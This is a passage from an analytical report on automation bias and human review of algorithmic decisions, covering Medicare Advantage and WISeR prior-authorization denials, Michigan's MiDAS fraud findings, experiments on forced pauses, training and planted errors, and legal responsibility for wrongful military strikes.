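Congress has continued to ask about this influence. *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care* (2026), from Senator Richard Blumenthal's office, cites federal figures showing that Humana's denial rate for skilled nursing facilities had reached 13.5 percent by June 2024, more than double its 2022 rate. The two senators, a Democrat and a Republican, asked Humana whether it still prohibits AI from making final denials, which predictive tools it uses, and how it keeps those tools from unduly influencing clinicians.

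Sutter, whose company works for hospitals and doctors, wants insurers to publish separate denial rates for requests that AI has screened and requests it has not. The comparison would be useful but hard to interpret, because the software holds back the more doubtful requests for reviewers, who should deny more of them. An insurer could more directly measure how much the software's notes influence reviewers by comparing their decisions on the same requests with and without the notes.

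## What appeals and audits reveal about denied claims

Insurers' records show how fast their reviewers worked. To find out how many denials were wrong, somebody has to judge the same cases again, in an appeal or an audit.

The most recent large set of appeal figures comes from *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (HHS OIG, 2026), a study by the US health department's inspector general. It covers requests to enter a skilled nursing facility, where patients get short-term nursing or therapy, often after a hospital stay. In June 2024, 19 Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12 percent of these requests. Patients and their doctors appealed 18 percent of the denials and won 95 percent of those appeals. The 19 insurers cover about 86 percent of Medicare Advantage enrollees, according to PALTmed (2026), an association of clinicians in long-term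 care.

UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth handled half of the requests. It denied 14 percent of them, compared with 11 percent for insurers that did their own reviews and 9 percent for other contractors. Patients won 97 percent of their appeals against naviHealth's denials.

Out of every 10,000 requests, the insurers denied 1,200, and patients appealed 216 of those denials. The insurers overturned 205 of the 216, or 95 percent, and upheld 11. This rate doesn't show how many denials were wrong overall, because the other 984 were never reviewed a second time.

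### How many denials were wrong

Suppose that every overturned denial was wrong and every upheld one was right. If u is the share of unappealed denials that were wrong, the share of all denials that were wrong is

(0.18 × 0.95) + (0.82 × u)

This is 17.1 percent if every unappealed denial was right and 99.1 percent if every one was wrong. The appeal figures alone are compatible with any value in between.

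Patients probably appeal more often when they have a strong case, which would make u lower than 95 percent. But appealing also takes energy and a clear head. *OIG MA Report Draws Health Plan Ire, but Expert Wants Transparency* (Connole, 2026) quotes the health policy researcher Miranda Yaver, who says older people with cognitive decline may find it especially hard. Some of the patients who needed the care most may therefore never have appealed.

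Audits of case files can narrow the range of estimates of how many denials are wrong. For a 2022 report, the inspector general's reviewers read the files behind a sample of denials for all kinds of care and judged 13 percent of the prior authorization denials to be wrong, according to the American Physical Therapy Association (APTA, 2022). Yet patients won more than 80 percent of their appeals in 2021, according to the Medicare Rights Center's *Medicare Advantage Plans Often Inappropriately Deny Access to Skilled Nursing Care*, so the denials that people appeal are evidently not typical.

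If 13 percent of the unappealed nursing-facility denials were wrong, then about 28 percent of all nursing-facility denials were wrong. The true figure may well be higher, because the 2022 audit found that facility stays after hospital care were among the areas with the most pronounced problems.

The minimum of 17.1 percent may be too high, because an overturned denial was not necessarily a mistake. If a doctor's office left out a document and sent it only with the appeal, the first reviewer could have judged the original file correctly, although a phone call might have produced the missing page. If new documents explained half of the overturned denials, the minimum would fall to about 8.6 percent. But in some of the cases that HHS OIG audited, the reviewers found that the records already in the file were sufficient, although the insurer had said there was too little documentation.

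Insurers also decide the first appeal themselves, and they may overturn a denial for non-medical reasons. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026), from the health policy research organisation KFF, explains that if an insurer rejects an appeal, an independent body hears the case. Losing there harms the insurer's star rating, a measure of its quality. If few patients appeal, an insurer may prefer to overturn the denial and avoid that risk.

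In KFF's figures, overturn rates vary among three kinds of facility. The last column gives the result of the same calculation for each, and the costs are what traditional Medicare paid per stay in 2023.

| Facility | Average cost | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals won | Share of denials that could be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility | $16,000 | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17–99% |
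| Inpatient rehabilitation | $24,000 | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13–82% |
| Long-term acute care hospital | $43,000 | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13–77% |

Patients won fewer appeals when the care cost more. Insurers may be conceding the cheap cases and contesting the expensive ones, or the medical need for the expensive ones may be less clear. Humana's reviewers split four to three over one expensive request. Missing paperwork alone doesn't explain the difference well, since doctors presumably leave documents out of requests for expensive hospitals too.

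Company policy seems to matter as well. HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, a companion study, found that overturn rates for inpatient rehabilitation ranged from 14 percent at one insurer to 86 percent at another. For nursing facilities, UnitedHealthcare reversed 99.7 percent of the denials that patients appealed, according to a July 2026 letter from two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. At that rate, an appeal hardly works as a second judgment, because the outcome depends mostly on whether the patient appeals.

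Appeals delay care even when patients win. Patients who appealed a nursing-facility denial waited about six days for a decision, and 17 percent waited ten days or more, often in the hospital.

### The insurers' objections

AHIP, the insurers' trade association, objects that the inspector general did not separate medical denials from administrative ones, such as those for missing documents or an out-of-network facility. It adds that doctors' offices often supply the missing information later, leading to a reversal. This is a fair objection to treating the overturn rate as an error rate. Yaver proposes requiring insurers to give a reason for every reversal, so that anyone could count how many reversals came from new documents, billing codes or a change in the patient's condition.

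Better Medicare Alliance (2026), which campaigns for Medicare Advantage, says the data are out of date because insurers have since dropped more than 15 percent of their prior authorizations in the programme. This probably spares some patients a wrong denial, but it does not show that reviewers judge the remaining requests any better. If insurers mainly stopped requiring authorization for services they nearly always approved, the number of wrong denials would hardly change.

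AHIP also cites the inspector general's 2018 estimate that Medicare had paid rehabilitation facilities $5.7 billion for care that was not reasonable and necessary. Appeal data cannot show how often an insurer makes such payments, because patients do not appeal approvals. The estimate does not, however, show that any particular denial was correct.

### The 90 percent error rate

The widely repeated claim that nH Predict, naviHealth's forecasting program, has a 90 percent error rate comes from a lawsuit against UnitedHealth. In the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), patients and the families or estates of patients allege that the company knows about this error rate and keeps using the program because only about 0.2 percent of policyholders appeal.

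The plaintiffs later give the basis for the 90 percent. They allege, "upon information and belief", that patients get over 90 percent of denials reversed through internal appeals or before federal administrative judges. If only 0.2 percent of patients appeal, this figure must be the share of appealed denials that were overturned. The two numbers together are almost no help in estimating how often the denials were wrong, since the same calculation as before gives a range from 0.18 percent to 99.98 percent.

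The inspector general's study makes the first number plausible as an overturn rate, since patients won 97 percent of their appeals against naviHealth. It does not support the second number, the alleged 0.2 percent appeal rate, because patients appealed 18 percent of nursing-facility denials, 90 times as many. The complaint's footnote for the 0.2 percent leads to a KFF report on Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, a different kind of insurance. For Medicare Advantage as a whole, Yaver cites a KFF appeal rate of 11.5 percent. The inspector general's study covers only requests for admission, while the plaintiffs also complain that UnitedHealth stopped paying partway through a stay. Patients may appeal those decisions more or less often.

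UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denies both allegations. A naviHealth spokesperson told Bloomberg Law that the company did not use the model to make coverage decisions, according to The Hospitalist.

Even a reliable overturn rate would not be the software's error rate, because a denial also depends on what a reviewer did with the forecast. Testing nH Predict would mean comparing its forecasts with the dates patients were ready to leave. LeadingAge's *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage*, from an association of care providers, nonetheless treats the 97 percent as evidence of how often algorithms or AI tools are wrong.

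The inspector general's figures compare companies, not decisions made with and without software, and they give little sign that naviHealth was unusual in losing appeals. It issued about 58 percent of all the denials. If patients appealed those as often as the other companies' denials, they won about 92 percent of their appeals against the other companies too. Some of the other companies may also have used software, so the comparison doesn't rule out a problem with nH Predict. UnitedHealth's internal records may be better evidence than any overturn rate. In March 2026, a federal judge ordered it to hand over records on whether it designed the technology to override doctors' judgment, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*.

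### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency did what nobody has done for the nursing-facility denials. It went back over the decisions that people had not appealed.

From October 2013 to August 2015, the agency used a computer system called MiDAS to detect benefit fraud and set penalties. Undark's *Government’s Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* (2020) describes how it worked. MiDAS searched the records of employers and claimants for signs of fraud, then sent a questionnaire to the person's mailbox on the benefits website. Many people had no reason to check that mailbox, and they had ten days to reply. They then received a letter saying that the agency had charged them with fraud. After a 30-day appeal period, MiDAS began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. In most cases, no human reviewed any of these steps.

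The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final results for 62,784 penalties that nobody had appealed.

| Who made the original finding | Cases | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

An earlier, higher figure of 93 percent is still cited. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported it after a partial review. In that review, the state had reversed 20,965 of 22,427 findings, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). If those cases are all among the 40,195 that the computer decided alone, the agency later reversed about 74 percent of the rest.

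Only 4,955 cases, about 7 percent, had gone through appeals. The agency reversed about 70 percent of the cases that nobody had appealed. That rate can't be applied to nursing facilities, because the patient is usually in hospital when the denial arrives and knows about it. But it shows that many wrong decisions can go unappealed.

The gap between 85 and 44 percent may not measure what the investigators contributed, because the agency did not assign cases at random. For instance, if the computer tended to decide a case alone when nobody had answered the questionnaire, those cases would include many innocent people who had never seen it. The cases that reached an investigator might have contained fewer errors to begin with.

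The figures also include only cases that ended in a penalty, so they leave out every flag that an investigator dismissed. Suppose that 85 percent of the flags investigators received were wrong, the same share as for the computer alone, and that investigators never dismissed a correct one. They would have had to dismiss about 86 percent of the wrong flags, or roughly 62,000 cases, to lower the share of wrong penalties to 44 percent. At the other extreme, they dismissed nothing, and the whole difference between 85 and 44 percent came from how the agency sorted the cases. A count of dismissed flags would show which of these is closer to what happened.

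Investigators may have caught some errors, but 44 percent of the penalties they were involved in were reversed on review. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) explains why, for the first 6,872 reversals of cases with some staff involvement. In 72 percent of them, the agency had spread a person's wages evenly over a three-month quarter. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first six weeks and then lost their job would appear to have earned $500 in each of the 13 weeks, including those in which they claimed benefits. An investigator who followed the agency's rule correctly would have confirmed the error. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this practice.

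Another 22.5 percent of these reversals relied on information the agency got after the original decision. In only 5 percent, the agency had found fraud even though it had not overpaid the person, a mistake that a careful reviewer should catch immediately. Spending more time on each case would therefore have helped less than improving the rule and calling the claimant.

Some of the data may also have been wrong. Government Technology reported that officials would neither confirm nor deny a problem in moving records to MiDAS from a 30-year-old mainframe. If the move did introduce errors, an investigator reading the same records would have had no way to notice them.

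People whose cases were reversed may still have owed money. The agency said that in most of these cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. MiDAS could correctly identify an overpayment and still wrongly accuse someone of fraud, because wage and claims records contain little evidence of intent.

### The WISeR pilot

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, has rarely required prior authorization. In January 2026 it began WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), a six-year pilot in six states. Doctors there must request approval for 13 services, including spinal injections and skin substitutes for wounds, or face a review before Medicare pays. A private company in each state checks the requests with the help of AI.

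Rising spending gives the government a reason to look closely at these services. Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care* cites KFF's finding that Medicare's average spending on a skin substitute rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024.

As a safeguard, a licensed clinician must make any decision to refuse payment. Critics doubt that this is enough to overcome automation bias. The companies' pay adds to the doubt, because they can collect up to 20 percent of the savings from denied care, according to Mondaq's description of a lawsuit by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. On a $21,200 skin substitute, that would be as much as $4,240. Appeals go to people at the same company, The Spokesman-Review's *Pilot program aims to cut waste in Medicare with AI* reported before the launch.

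Early approval rates in the WISeR pilot were low. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*, citing a Washington Post investigation, reports that in Texas, officials estimated that companies approved 62 percent of requests on the first try. The newsletter, which opposes the pilot, also reports that approvals made up only 47 percent of one contractor's decisions in Washington state up to 30 March. The EFF contrasts the Texas figure with an approval rate of about 92 percent in Medicare Advantage. That comparison is unfair to WISeR, because the government chose these services for being prone to waste and fraud, and doctors' offices were still learning what to submit. But the Texas company, Cohere Health, says its technology only automates approvals and never denies care. If so, its clinicians turned down or sent back nearly four requests in ten, and nobody outside has checked how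 many of those decisions were right.

Requests were also slow to process. The pilot's target is 72 hours, but an executive at an Ohio urology practice estimated that they took about two weeks. In *New Medicare program using AI leaves WA patients in pain*, Fu describes Keith Magnuson, an 83-year-old in Seattle who can barely walk 100 yards. WISeR refused one component of his back treatment, which blocked the whole procedure. In CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays*, the head of Oklahoma's contractor acknowledges "an aggressive rollout". TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* cites records obtained by the EFF showing that within three months Medicare had demanded information or an improvement plan from at least four of the six companies. Some of these delays may disappear as the systems become more stable.

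The pilot has clearly reduced the amount of care. Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared the six pilot states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0 percent and the other services by 19.5 percent. The drop includes patients whom a clinician refused, patients still waiting, and patients whose doctors stopped requesting approval. Neprash said they can't yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. Doctors with no stake in the savings could review a random sample of the refused requests to find out whether that care was necessary.

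## Tests of ways to make review work

Researchers have tested several ways to help reviewers miss fewer errors, mostly on students and paid online participants. Some helped people notice wrong advice, though often by less than the studies' headline results suggest.

### Judging before seeing the answer

A reviewer who has to form an opinion before seeing the software's answer cannot simply adopt that answer. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested this idea with 150 people in Spain. The participants read witness statements about three criminal cases and rated each defendant's probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A supposed AI also gave a rating, which contradicted the witnesses in the third case. The experiment imitated RisCanvi, a program that rates Catalan prisoners' risk of reoffending. Officials see its rating first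 and then confirm or change it.

In the third case, 66.2 percent of the people who judged before seeing the AI's rating were right, compared with 36.8 percent of those who judged after seeing it. The first group then saw the AI's rating, which was wrong, and could confirm or change their own. Only 43.2 percent of their final answers were right, compared with 34.2 percent of the other group's, a difference that could be due to chance. A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, had a similar result. Judging first made the initial ratings more accurate, but after people saw the wrong advice, only about three in ten in either group got all three misleading cases right.

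Few people fully adopted the wrong rating. Of the 74 who judged first in the original experiment, 10 ended up agreeing with the AI and 32 settled on "medium". A medical director has no middle option, so the experiment cannot show whether a doctor with similar doubts would approve or reject a denial.

The results suggest that an organisation should keep the reviewer's first judgment instead of inviting the reviewer to revise it. An insurer could record a doctor's opinion before revealing the software's flag, and send the case to another doctor if the opinion and the flag differ. Agudo and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement but did not test it. In theirs, people decide, software provides a second opinion, and an auditor or committee settles disagreements. Reviewing claims this way would be slow, because a doctor would have to read every file without the software's help.

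The benefit did not disappear in every experiment. Agudo and colleagues describe one by Green and Chen in which people predicted whether defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial. Participants were most accurate when they made predictions both before and after seeing an algorithm's estimate.

### Forced pauses and advice on request

A short delay is less of a burden on reviewers than a full independent judgment. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI made suggestions, a quarter of which were wrong. Some participants saw the suggestion immediately. Others had to wait 30 seconds for it, click a button to ask for it, or answer the question themselves first. The table shows how well people found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong.

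| How the AI's suggestion appeared | Found the right ingredient | Followed the AI | Made a different mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | – | – |
| Immediately | 8% | 64% | 27% |
| After a wait, a request or a first answer | 27% | 48% | 26% |

The share of wrong suggestions that people rejected rose from 36 to 52 percent, but people working without the AI still found the right ingredient almost twice as often as those who had to wait, ask or answer first. The three methods did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show which is best.

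Across all the meals, people found the right ingredient about equally often with these methods (57 percent) and with immediate advice (56 percent). They did better when the AI was wrong, so they must have done slightly worse when it was right. A forced pause may make reviewers reject some correct flags too.

Buçinca and colleagues write that people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped them most, but the evidence is weaker than this suggests. On a five-point scale, people rated their wish to use the system at 3.62 with the forced methods and 3.78 with immediate advice, and the difference was not significant. People who liked or trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong, but this could simply mean that trusting people follow more advice, good and bad. Even so, a manager who chooses the version of the software that users prefer may choose the one with which they miss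 more errors.

A 30-second pause adds 8.3 hours to the review of 1,000 flags. For the 300,000 claims that Cigna's doctors denied in two months, it would have added 2,500 hours to the roughly 100 hours they spent. The doctors would also have had no patient record to read during the pause, whereas Buçinca's participants had the meal in front of them.

### Explanations and confidence scores

An explanation can expose an error only if the reader checks it against something else. In the meal experiment, every AI suggestion came with an explanation that included a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised. When the AI was wrong, it had missed the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. People could have noticed the omission by comparing the list with the photograph, but those who were shown the explanation right away found the right ingredient only 8 percent of the time.

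Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people often treat the presence of an explanation as a sign that the software is competent, which would make them agree with its advice more often, whether the advice is right or wrong. Some participants also saw a confidence score when the AI was unsure, but this made no significant difference. Every suggestion came with an explanation, so the experiment cannot show the effect of the explanations alone.

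Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 analysis linked explanations to larger gains, but those gains could come entirely from people agreeing more often with correct advice. According to Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop*, explanations help only under specific conditions, especially when engaging with them is easier than doing the task unaided and the user has a reason to look closely.

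By that standard, a note that a diagnosis "does not match" the treatment does not help a medical director, because it only repeats the flag. The director could check in a few seconds a note that the patient can walk 50 metres without help, if it linked to the physiotherapist's entry. Even that note would not help a director whose employer rewards only the number of cases finished.

### Warnings and training

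The NASA report by Skitka includes a second experiment with the unreliable flight aid, involving 144 students. One group was told, as usual, that they could check the aid against their gauges and map. Another was told that they must check it. A third was also taught about automation bias, the errors it causes and how to avoid them.

The students followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong instructions after the usual training, 3.31 after being told they must check, and 2.59 after learning about automation bias. Only the training about automation bias made a statistically significant difference. Some students also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction, which had no effect. A box that doctors must tick to confirm they have read the file seems unlikely to work much better.

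None of this training reduced omission errors. The students also flew immediately after their training, so the experiment does not show whether the benefit would last for weeks. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* describes a similar benefit from warnings for non-experts doing a simulated medical task. The study found no evidence that the benefit depended on whether the AI made false alarms or missed real cases.

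Training costs reviewers almost no time on each case, so it is worth trying even if the benefit fades.

### Answering for accuracy or for speed

In a study published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick required people on simulated flights to justify their strategies and results. According to Cummings, these participants made fewer omission and commission errors and performed better overall. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a simulated combat task in which 52 students identified targets with an aid that was 60 or 80 percent reliable. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those the researchers held accountable.

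Accountability had no significant effect on the professional pilots Mosier and colleagues tested, perhaps because pilots already expect to answer for what happens on a flight. Doctors and officers may be more like the pilots than like the students in this respect.

Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, found few experiments on accountability among people who work with automation, and noted that nobody knew how long the effect of accountability lasted. Wilkins also cites a review of accountability between people, which found that the benefits were greatest when people knew before making a decision that they would have to explain themselves, and did not know their audience. But reviewers at work usually know who will judge them and what that person rewards.

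Cigna held Debby Day accountable for the number of cases she handled, so the extra minutes she spent correcting a nurse's mistake lowered her score. If the score had counted the errors she caught, those minutes would have raised it. An employer can measure speed automatically, but measuring accuracy takes effort. Unless the employer makes that effort, a rule that makes doctors responsible for both will favour speed in practice.

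### Planted errors

Airports already measure how accurately screeners review X-ray images of bags during ordinary work. With threat image projection, software adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the images of some passengers' bags. Airports use it because real threats are rare, and many countries require it (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). The airport knows which images it altered, so it can calculate the share of planted threats that each screener catches and identify screeners who catch too few.

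This rate applies to real threats only if the planted ones look like them. Riz à Porta and colleagues warn that some planted images look unrealistic, either because of visual flaws or because nobody would pack a bag that way. A screener might learn to spot the fakes and still miss a real bomb.

Planting errors may also help reviewers catch real ones, by making errors more common. In that case, reviewers might become less watchful if an organisation stopped planting errors after a month.

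An insurer could take old denials that independent doctors had judged wrong and put them back in the queue with new names and dates. If a reviewer approved one of these denials, the system would cancel it before any letter went out. The planted errors would have to be as hard to find as real ones. If most were as easy to spot as Cigna's mistaking toenail fungus for a sexually transmitted disease, the measured detection rate would be too high.

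For an army, false targets would be easier to plant if they were places rather than people, because it can be sure that a building is a school. It could add an old entry that describes the school as a barracks and see whether reviewers compare it with a recent satellite image. If they all approved the planted target, someone could bomb the school, so the army would have to run such tests in exercises or on copies of old target lists. Staff may behave differently there because they know that no strike will follow.

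### Second reviewers and caps on cases

Skitka's second experiment also compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs, and the pairs made about as many errors. In each pair, only the pilot could press the buttons. The co-pilot watched the same screen and had 75 multiplication problems to work through. The result is evidence against adding a busy colleague, but it is little evidence about adding a second doctor who reads the file separately without knowing what the first one decided.

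Cummings recommends involving as few people as possible in a decision, because people often make less effort in a group, a tendency known as social loafing. Having two people review each flag separately might avoid this, but it doubles the reviewing time and leads to more wrongful rejections if either person can reject a flag. Two doctors who each wrongly reject 5 percent of correct flags would together reject almost 10 percent, if their mistakes are independent.

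A cap on cases per hour would protect reviewers from targets like Cigna's four minutes per request. The experiments described here do not test a cap directly, because they changed the time available for each case, not the number of cases waiting. They do suggest that how people use the time matters. Under a cap of six cases an hour, a doctor could still sign all six in the first minute. Anyone who sets a cap therefore also needs to plant errors among the cases, to measure whether the extra time improves detection.

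### A plan for one claims unit

The following example combines these measures. Its figures are assumptions chosen to show the method, not data from an insurer.

Four doctors each spend six hours a day reviewing flags. They receive 480 flags a day between them, which gives them three minutes for each. The unit wants no more than 3 percent of its denials to be wrong.

The unit first asks outside doctors to read the full files behind 300 randomly chosen flags, and they judge 30 of the flags, or 10 percent, to be wrong. Over the next 20 working days, the unit adds ten wrong denials and ten correct ones to the queue each day. Reviewing these takes the unit's doctors about an hour a day in total. They reject 90 of the 200 wrong denials and 10 of the 200 correct ones. Their detection rate is 45 percent, give or take seven points, and by the error formula, about 6 percent of the unit's denials are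 wrong.

The unit then has to find out whether more time would help. Suppose the file contains evidence of the mistake for 90 percent of the planted errors. The doctors caught half of those errors in three minutes. If the search formula from earlier holds, they would catch half of the remaining detectable errors with every additional three minutes.

| Minutes per flag | Detection rate | Share of denials that are wrong | Doctors needed |
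|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 45% | 6.0% | 4.2 |
| 6 | 68% | 3.7% | 8.3 |
| 7.5 | 74% | 2.9% | 10.4 |
| 12 | 84% | 1.8% | 16.7 |

To reach its goal, the unit needs 7.5 minutes per flag and between 10 and 11 doctors, including the time for planted files. The extra work would prevent about 14 wrong denials a day. Each would take 2.7 hours of a doctor's time to prevent, which is a lot for a vitamin D test but little for a stay in a nursing facility. Before hiring anyone, the unit should give a few of its doctors 7.5 minutes per flag for a month and plant errors again, because real doctors may not improve as steadily as the formula predicts.

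If the doctors saw only billing codes, and the codes revealed the mistake in 20 percent of wrong flags, the unit could not reach its goal no matter how many doctors it had. Even with unlimited time, 8.6 percent of its denials would be wrong.

Correcting the software may be cheaper. If the unit fixed the rules behind half of the wrong flags, only about 5 percent of flags would be wrong, and the original four doctors would just meet the goal at three minutes per review. But their detection rate might fall as errors became rarer, so the unit would have to keep measuring it.

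### The same plan in a strike cell

Much of this plan would fail in a strike cell, a team that chooses and attacks targets as they appear. If a target will leave in five minutes, nobody can spend 7.5 minutes reviewing it or wait for a second officer to settle a disagreement. Cummings writes that Patriot operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution, a third of the pause that helped people with the meals. More staff would let the cell handle more targets at once, but would not increase the time available for each one.

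The 3 percent goal would also be hard to defend, since it allows 30 wrong targets in every 1,000 strikes. A cell that cannot find out who its targets really were would not know whether it had met the goal.

Some parts of the plan would still work because they happen before the timed review begins. Officers can learn about automation bias and practise on planted errors in exercises, and designers can put a recent photograph beside each target. CSET concludes that organisational efforts against automation bias can succeed, but accidents remain possible, especially under stress. An officer who rejects 80 percent of planted errors in an exercise may therefore reject a smaller share of real errors in battle.

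Many military targets do not need to be chosen quickly. American staff chose the targets for the first day of the Iran war before it began, and the school in Minab had been in the database for years. For targets chosen in advance, an army could have a second analyst classify each site from recent images, without seeing the database's classification, and hold back every target where the two classifications differ.

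## Who answers for a wrongful strike

A wrongful strike can break international law even if nobody committed a crime. Everyone who plans or decides on an attack has a duty to check the target, but a criminal court can convict only a person with a guilty state of mind.

### The duty to verify a target

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The United States and Israel never joined the treaty, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) considers this duty customary law, which binds them anyway.

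The article sets no minimum time. Governments usually take "feasible" to mean practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute and believed a missile was coming at them. An officer reviewing a list of junior suspects whom the army plans to bomb in their homes faces no such threat.

Whether a 20-second review can satisfy Article 57 therefore depends on what else the army did and could have done. If an analyst had already examined each target, as the Israeli military says, a quick look by one officer would not by itself breach the duty. If officers checked only that a junior suspect was male, as Abraham's sources said, the army did not do everything feasible, because it had the raw intelligence and enough people to read it.

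The more sensible reading of the duty to verify targets is that urgency can excuse an army from further checks when the enemy creates it, but not when the army's own quota does. No international court seems to have settled the point. The army could reply that it was attacking hundreds of targets a day and had no time for more checks. Speed does have military value, because enemy fighters scatter once a war begins, and the law gives commanders some discretion over how they use their staff. But the army chose the number of targets, and if its own pace could make verification infeasible, it could escape the duty by planning more attacks than its staff could check.

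A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the UN war crimes prosecutor called the duty to verify targets "high but not absolute". It wrote that a commander must set up an effective system to collect and evaluate intelligence about targets. On this view, an army can breach the duty years before anyone reviews a flagged target. It could do so by keeping analysts' notes in a system that isn't connected to the target database, as the American military reportedly did before the Minab strike.

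Villar argues in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* that approving an AI-generated target profile cannot amount to a proper legal assessment, because the software has stripped away the context. For instance, a civilian who joins in the fighting loses legal protection only while taking part. Whether a strike is lawful may then depend on what the person is doing at that moment, which a score based on past behaviour cannot show.

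Military Times describes a case in which context mattered. In Kirkuk, Iraq, in 2004, two young men were firing a machine gun from a car to celebrate their brother's wedding. The American squad leader Nick Ellison came across them, saw panic in one man's eyes, and ordered his soldiers to hold fire.

Villar's conclusion is too broad, because an officer who receives a flag can still examine the evidence behind it if the system displays that evidence and the commander allows enough time.

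### Why criminal charges tend to fail

The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians. The accused must normally have acted with intent and knowledge. An officer who honestly believed that a man was a militant did not intend to attack a civilian, so relying on a faulty system tends to defeat the charge. The statute does not require the mistake to be reasonable, although judges may doubt that a very unreasonable one was honest.

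A known error rate complicates this defence. Suppose an officer approves 50 names, knowing that 10 percent of the flags are wrong. The officer should expect about five mistakes, and the chance of at least one is 99.5 percent if the errors are independent. ICC judges have held that the accused must have been virtually certain of the result, not merely aware of a risk. A prosecutor could argue that this officer was virtually certain to kill civilians. The officer's lawyers would answer that, in each attack, the officer thought the man was nine times as likely to be a militant as a civilian.

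The defence would probably win at the ICC, because the crime there concerns the intended target of a particular attack. But the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as enough to prove the mental element of unlawful attacks on civilians, so the outcome could depend on the court.

It may be easier to prosecute someone for the expected deaths of bystanders. The Rome Statute also makes it a crime to launch an attack knowing it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm. Abraham's sources said officers estimated this harm beforehand and compared it with a limit, so the person who approved the limit could hardly claim ignorance. But this is a crime under the statute only in international conflicts, and lawyers disagree about whether the war in Gaza is one.

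Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander can be guilty of failing to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes that the commander knew or should have known about. "Should have known" is a lower standard than intent, but the doctrine applies only if a subordinate committed a crime. Software cannot commit a crime, and a reviewer who made an honest mistake has not committed one. In that case, the doctrine does not cover the commander, even one who ignored reports of wrong flags.

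The same committee applied similar reasoning to a case that closely resembles Minab. In 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. Intelligence staff had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav arms agency, and the databases that should have exposed the error did not show the embassy's new location. The committee concluded that the aircrew were not responsible because others had given them the wrong target. It also considered it inappropriate to prosecute senior leaders, because they had relied on wrong information from another agency.

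National military law can reach further. American military law, for example, covers negligent dereliction of duty and negligent homicide, neither of which requires an intent to kill civilians. But the military has to decide to prosecute its own members for following its own procedures.

### What the state owes

A state can be responsible for a wrongful strike even if no individual is guilty. Additional Protocol I makes each side in a war responsible for all acts of its armed forces and liable, where appropriate, to pay compensation for violations. A claimant would have to show that the state breached a duty, such as the duty to verify, but not which officer was at fault. This helps when an error passes from a database manager to an analyst to a commander, each of whom contributed a little. However, a state that took every feasible precaution and still made a mistake might owe nothing.

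Claims against states are hard to enforce. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and national courts usually refuse to judge another country's military operations. Iran sued the United States in the International Court over Flight 655, and the two countries settled in 1996. The United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims without admitting liability. It also paid China $28 million for its embassy building in Belgrade and $4.5 million for the people killed and injured. In both cases, a government pressed the claim. The family of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, whom an American strike killed in Iraq in 2024, received a letter of condolence.

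In *War Torts* (2016), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed making states answer for serious harm from autonomous weapons even when no individual has committed a war crime. This would compensate families and give armies a financial reason to reduce errors. It would not satisfy someone who thinks a particular person deserves blame.

### The responsibility-gap argument

A responsibility gap is a harm for which no person meets the usual conditions of blame. Andreas Matthias introduced the idea in a 2004 article on machines that learn. His argument has three main steps:

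1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about its behaviour and have enough control over it.
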